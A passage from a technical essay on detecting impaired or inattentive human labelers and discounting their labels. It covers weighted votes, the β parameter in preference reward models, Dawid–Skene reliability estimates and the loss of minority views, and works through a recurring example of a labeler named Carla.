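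These differences are far too small to identify an impaired person. They are also differences in agreement rather than accuracy, and having to compare two replies of similar quality could cause both slow reading and disagreement. De Langis and colleagues suggest flagging abnormally fast reading as a possible sign of low quality. That may make sense for extreme cases, but within the ordinary range, faster readers agreed more.

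### Asking people or measuring their bodies

The organiser could ask Carla how tired she is, or measure her pupils or heart rate. Either would give evidence about her state that doesn't depend on her labels, as long as it tracks her performance. Asking her has two problems. As discussed earlier, how tired people feel correlates poorly with how accurate they are, and Carla has a reason to hide a hangover from someone who might stop paying her.

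The mouse experiments described earlier give a rough idea of what to expect from physical measurements. Suppose a sensor did as well with people as the classifier did at telling a mouse's best state from its poor ones, and was right 78% of the time in both states. If a labeler was impaired for 10% of her work, only 28% of the sensor's warnings would be correct, because she spends much more time fit than impaired.

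Collecting this evidence poses a serious risk to privacy. A record of someone's pupils or heart rate could reveal an illness, a pregnancy or a drinking problem to their employer. Even ordinary logs are risky. De Langis and colleagues warn that mouse tracking could reveal who a participant is, and Rzeszotarski and Kittur note that a logging script can send sensitive data without alerting the user. Rzeszotarski and Kittur asked workers to opt in, which protects them, but those who are drinking at work will probably decline.

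### Comparing a stronger model with a weaker one

Chatbot companies also collect preferences from their users by occasionally showing two replies and asking which is better. They can't easily use gold items or repeats, because users write their own questions. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) suggest taking the two replies from different models, one stronger than the other. A careful user should choose the stronger model's reply more than half the time, while someone who clicks at random will choose it half the time.

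Let $\mu$ be the chance that a fully attentive user prefers the stronger model's reply, and let $\eta$ be a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. The probability that the user picks the stronger model's reply is

$$\tfrac12+\eta\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right).$$

In one of Cai and Li's pairs of models, $\mu$ is 0.74, so an attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time and a careless user picks it 50% of the time. These are the same rates as Carla's agreement with Ben. The company would need about 23 comparisons to tell the two users apart, or 28 by the exact calculation. For a much more unequal pair, with a $\mu$ of 0.98, five would be enough. If both replies come from the same model, $\mu$ is 0.5 and the method can't work.

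The company also has to know $\mu$. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a $\mu$ of 0.6, or barely attentive ($\eta$ = 0.2) with a $\mu$ of 1. Cai and Li mostly assume that $\mu$ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest that experts could estimate it from a few tens of comparisons, which seems too few. If experts preferred the stronger model in 74% of 50 comparisons, the true figure could plausibly be between 62% and 86%. The attentiveness of a user who picks it 62% of the time could then be anywhere from 0.33 to 1.

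Cai and Li tested the method on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes, so the tests don't show whether the model describes real people. The model also gives each user one fixed level of attentiveness. The company could estimate a separate level for each evening, but someone who sees a comparison only occasionally won't make 23 in one evening.

Unusual taste is another problem. Someone who likes the weaker model's poems as much as the stronger model's will look careless even if she reads them closely. Carla will also look careless if two drinks make her prefer entertaining replies and the weaker model happens to write them.

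### When the majority is wrong

If an organiser has no gold items and trains a detector to predict from response times or mouse movements when a labeler will disagree with the majority, the detector will reproduce the majority's mistakes, because its training data counts correct labels as errors wherever the majority is wrong.

In the earlier X-ray example, Carla disagreed with the other readers only when she was rested, because she found subtle fractures that they all missed. If she also looks longer at each X-ray when she is rested, the detector will learn to treat longer viewing times as a sign of impairment, and more data would only reinforce this error.

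Jung and Lease warn that agreement among labelers can't protect against a bias the whole crowd shares. They also point out that agreement is hard to use while labeling is under way, because the other labelers may not have answered the same item yet.

A detector trained on gold items avoids the problem if the gold answers come from a better source, such as a later scan that shows the fracture clearly. But if the answers come from a vote among the same readers, they will omit the same fractures.

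## Does discounting suspect labels improve what is learned?

Suppose the organiser has good reason to think that Carla was impaired on Tuesday evening. The organiser could discard Carla's labels from that evening or give them less weight. For class labels, probability theory gives the right discount, but applying it often improves the results only slightly. For preferences, there are several ways to discount a choice, and one of them can actually increase the choice's weight.

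### The best weight for a vote

Carla answers yes to a question, while Nora and Omar, who work separately and are always 70% accurate, answer no. The classes are balanced and everyone's errors are independent. If Carla's accuracy is $p$, her vote multiplies the odds of yes by $p/(1-p)$. Nora's and Omar's votes each divide the odds by 0.7/0.3. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each vote should have a weight of

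$$w=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The answer with the larger total weight is the more probable one, so no other way of combining the votes makes fewer mistakes than choosing it. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits this rule to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush. Nora and Omar's combined weight is 1.69.

| What the organiser knows about Carla | Carla's weight | Probability that Carla is right |
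|---|---|---|
| She is fit | 2.20 | 62% |
| Only her average accuracy | 0.85 | 30% |
| She is impaired | 0 | 16% |

The organiser would reverse her answer if she learned that Carla is fit, but would only become more confident in it if she learned that Carla is impaired.

The same is true over many items. A simple majority of these three labelers is right 78.4% of the time, and an organiser who always knew Carla's state would be right 80.0% of the time. The gain comes entirely from the items Carla labels while fit, where following her label alone gives 90% accuracy instead of the majority's 87%. When Carla is impaired, the organiser is right 70% of the time whether she counts Carla's vote or ignores it, because without that vote the organiser has to toss a coin whenever Nora and Omar disagree.

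Knowing the labelers' states improves accuracy more when more of them switch between states. If all three labelers switched independently between Carla's two states, knowing everyone's state would raise accuracy from 78% to 86%. The 86% is an upper limit because a real organiser would have to infer the states.

Weights also have to differ enough to change the outcome. With three votes, one labeler can overrule the other two only if her weight exceeds theirs combined. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert and seven mediocre labelers, with three labels per item. A reliability-weighted vote and a simple majority both recovered 85.4% of the true labels, while Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7%. The weighted vote beat the majority only when some labelers did worse than chance or made different errors on the two classes.

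### When the organiser is only fairly sure

If the organiser is 80% sure that Carla is fit, Carla's expected accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%, which gives her a weight of 1.52. Nora and Omar still outvote her. Averaging the two weights instead would give her 0.8 × 2.20 = 1.76 and wrongly let her overrule them. The organiser has to be at least 86% sure that Carla is fit before her vote should prevail. As before, the organiser has to estimate that probability from other items, so that no vote counts twice.

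Berend and Kontorovich prove a similar result for a labeler whose accuracy the organiser knows only from a few checked answers. If every accuracy was equally plausible beforehand, and the labeler got $r$ of $m$ answers right, the best weight is

$$\ln\frac{r+1}{m-r+1}.$$

A labeler who gets three out of three answers right therefore has a weight of 1.39. The raw success rate of 100% would give an infinite weight, and that labeler would overrule all the others.

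They also simulated groups of five labelers with accuracies drawn at random. Weights based on raw success rates needed about 60 checked answers per labeler to beat a cruder rule that set each weight to accuracy minus one half. The formula above did better than both throughout. An organiser who estimates accuracy separately for each evening will rarely have that many checked answers, so she needs this kind of caution more than one who estimates a single accuracy per person.

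When there are no checked answers, the weights have to come from how much the workers agree. Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, propose an iterative weighted vote that approximates the best rule. It was at least as accurate as the leading methods of the time and about a hundred times faster, but it too gives each worker a fixed reliability.

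### A lower β is not a smaller weight

A reward model learns from preferences by adjusting the values it gives to replies. Let $\Delta$ be the value of the chosen reply minus the value of the rejected one. Each choice pulls $\Delta$ upwards, and the pull is the slope of the log-likelihood. An organiser who distrusts a choice could lower its β or multiply its log-likelihood by a weight $w$:

$$\text{pull with a lower }\beta=\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}},\qquad \text{pull with a weight }w=\frac{w}{1+e^{\Delta}}.$$

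*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes another option, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017. They assumed that people follow the Boltzmann model for 90% of their choices and choose at random for the rest. The last column of the table applies this idea to someone who guesses half the time.

| Fitted difference $\Delta$ | Full trust (β = 1) | β = 0.25 | Weight of 0.25 | Guesses half the time |
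|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 (the choice is a surprise) | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 4 (the choice is as expected) | 0.018 | 0.067 | 0.004 | 0.012 |

At a difference of 4, lowering β from 1 to 0.25 makes the pull almost four times as strong. The model already gives this choice a probability of 98% when β is 1, which leaves little to learn, but only 73% when β is 0.25, so training keeps increasing the difference. The pull is stronger with the lower β at any difference above about 2.3.

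The final estimates can differ too, because a lower β makes the fitted differences larger. If Carla picks reply A over reply B 88% of the time, the fitted difference is 2 with a β of 1. Giving all her choices a weight of 0.25 leaves it at 2, while giving them a β of 0.25 raises it to 8. A difference of 8 is right if Carla really is that noisy, but wrong if the organiser only meant to rely on her less.

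The guessing model suits the running example best, since Carla guesses when she is impaired. It is also the only one of the three that discounts a label more as the choice becomes more surprising. This protects the reward model from random clicks, but also makes it slow to learn from someone with an unusual opinion.

### A language model that judges the choice

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choices alone can't determine a separate β for each comparison, so the organiser needs information beyond the choices.

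Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, get this information from a language model. It estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and the method then sets

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. For the larger of Horter and colleagues' two datasets, $k$ was 30 and $\theta$ was 0.40. A $D$ of 0.3 then gives a β of 0.95, and a $D$ of 0.5 gives 0.05, so the formula works almost like a switch. They describe this as downweighting, but their training formula multiplies the difference in value by β. When that difference is 4, a label with a β of 0.05 therefore affects training slightly more than one with a β of 1.

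Their datasets consist of questions that tend to trigger known biases. In the best-known example, Linda is a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Many people say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 questions covering eight biases. The larger, CogBias, has about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases.

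The researchers simulated the labels instead of collecting them from people. For each question, they recorded three preferences for the biased answer and one for the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it to train a language model. The table shows how often the language model then answered new questions correctly.

| Dataset | Before training | Trained with β = 1 | Trained with β from the judge |
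|---|---|---|---|
| CogBias (2,900 test questions) | 42.4% | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| BRU (21 test questions) | about 41% | about 10% | 49.2% |

The method clearly protected training from the biased labels. Setting β to other fixed values or to random ones worked no better than setting it to 1. On BRU, the improvement over the untrained model could be due to chance. On CogBias, the method also helped when biased and correct labels were equally common, with 82.7% of answers correct, compared with 47.9% when β was 1. Scores on a separate test of truthfulness hardly changed.

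But the method doesn't infer a labeler's state. If Carla is drunk when she reads about Linda, she is equally drunk whichever answer she gives, yet the method would assign her a β near 1 for the correct answer and near 0 for the biased one. Horter and colleagues designed it this way to keep correct answers to tricky questions. When they based β on the question alone, accuracy on BRU fell to 9.4%, no better than with a fixed β.

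The improvement therefore depends on the judge's assessment of the answers. For the 21 biases in CogBias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most 1 point. The study doesn't compare these results with those of a model trained only on the judge's preferred answers, so it doesn't show that the labels added anything to the judge's assessment.

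The method also uses some known answers, which serve much the same purpose as gold items. For CogBias, the researchers annotated 20 examples of each bias and reversed the judge's scores for biases that it consistently got backwards. They chose $k$ and $\theta$ by testing how well different settings separated correct from biased preferences on validation questions. The threshold for BRU was the median score, which can be calculated without known answers.

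This is a reasonable way to repair labels when people make recognisable mistakes and the judge is more reliable than they are. It is much harder to justify for matters of taste, where the judge would replace the labeler's opinion with its own. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but argue that the method is defensible because it applies only where psychologists have shown people to be less rational.

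### Weighting preference data by reliability

In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the Dawid–Skene model to chatbot preferences. The "true label" of each comparison is A, B or a tie. They measure each labeler's reliability as the average of the three diagonal entries in the labeler's confusion matrix, and they drop comparisons whose estimated true label is a tie.

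The method then measures how far the labelers agree on each remaining comparison. Let $P$ be the share of votes for A, with each vote weighted by its labeler's reliability and ties left out. The weight in training is

$$\tfrac12\big[1+\tanh(1-H(P))\big],$$

where the entropy $H(P)$ is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the vote is evenly split. This is a weight on the log-likelihood, not a change in β. A unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 vote among equally reliable labelers gets 0.59, and an even split gets 0.50. Huang and colleagues say that contentious comparisons receive a minimal weight, but with this formula they still count for more than half as much as unanimous ones. Dropping ties probably matters more, since it removes 29% of the comparisons in one dataset, compared with 12% under ordinary voting.

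That dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 labelers. The researchers trained a small Llama model on it, then measured how often the model's replies beat those of an older GPT-4 model on a set of difficult requests.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary preference training | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights only | 42.5% |
| Dawid–Skene labels only | 45.4% |
| Both | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the Dawid–Skene labels. Results elsewhere were mixed. With a Qwen model, the full method lowered the win rate on the same requests from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gain, from 6.1% to 26.1%, came from a training method that had performed very badly on the other dataset. The result was still below the 36.9% the Llama model achieved before any preference training.

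The method gives each person one fixed reliability, so it can't discount the labels from Carla's bad evening without also discounting those from her good mornings. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, has no labeler names, so the researchers treated each position in the list of labels as if it were a person. In MultiPref, the lowest reliabilities mostly belonged to people who had labeled very few comparisons. Estimating a separate reliability for each evening would make this shortage of data much worse.

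### When the dissenter is right

Dawid–Skene judges labelers by how well they agree with each other, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls "a popularity contest for labels". Labelers who are right when the others are wrong lose influence, like Carla when she was rested and found fractures that every other reader missed. Labelers who have a legitimate difference of opinion also lose influence.

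Suppose a few labelers have a stricter standard for hate speech than the rest. If the one-coin model estimates that one of them is right only 40% of the time, it gives her vote a weight of −0.41, so her judgment that a post is hateful counts as evidence that it isn't. A full confusion matrix can represent her strictness better, but it still treats the majority's standard as the truth.

This is a serious problem for preference data. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets that Huang and colleagues used. They attribute most disagreements to individual preferences, and say that over 75% were influenced by factors such as a reply's length or complexity, or an unclear request. But they classified disagreements by reading the requests and replies, without information about the labelers' condition. If a labeler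 chose the shorter reply because she was too tired to read the longer one, her choice would look like a difference in taste.

An organiser can reduce the harm by recording how labelers split instead of a single answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that aggregation determines which interpretations remain available to a learning system. If 70% of labelers prefer A, recording that percentage preserves the minority view that a single label of "A" would erase.

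Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested this on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts that three people each labeled as hateful, offensive or normal. On posts where the labelers disagreed, a classifier trained on the split in their votes was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 57.9% for one trained on majority labels and 54.5% for one that modeled labelers individually. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changing the training can't solve the problem. However, HateXplain has no correct labels apart from its labelers' votes, so a classifier that gave minority views more weight would have little chance of scoring higher. On posts disputed between hateful and offensive, both alternatives were less confident in their mistakes. Average confidence in those mistakes fell from 71% with majority labels to 65% when the classifier learned from the split,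 and to 50% when it modeled individuals.

Keeping the labelers' disagreement in the data doesn't show whether the dissenter was impaired. In HateXplain, 73% of the pairs of labelers who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or offensive had highlighted substantially overlapping words as their reasons. Both labelers in such a pair had probably read the post, but one could still have been tired and applying a different standard from usual.

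The organiser could therefore ask for a second label. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) mentions using an additional annotator to break ties, and notes that extra labels compete with new items for the same budget. Asking the same person again on another day is more informative about impairment. Suppose Carla disagreed with Nora and Omar when her state was unknown, and she gives the same answer when she is known to be fit. If her errors on the two days are independent, her answers have a combined weight of 3.04, against 1.69 for Nora's and Omar's, and the probability that she is right rises from 30% to 79%.

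Carla would disagree with both of them on about 21 items in every 100, so rechecking those items is practical. The organiser should also recheck some items on which she agreed with them, without telling her which are which. Otherwise she may learn that a repeated question means she was in the minority, and change her answer to fit in.

Fixing the rule before looking at the labels also helps. An organiser who decides afterwards which evenings were suspect can discard the answers she dislikes, perhaps without realising it. A safer rule depends on the labeler's circumstances or on gold items with undisputed answers. For example, it could discount any evening on which someone gets three or more of eight gold items wrong. Such a rule treats Carla's labels the same whether or not she agreed with the majority.

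Such a rule can still be unfair. Discounting everything from the night shift would mostly exclude the people who work nights, and discounting slow answers could exclude people working in a second language. The organiser should check whose labels the rule would remove before applying it.
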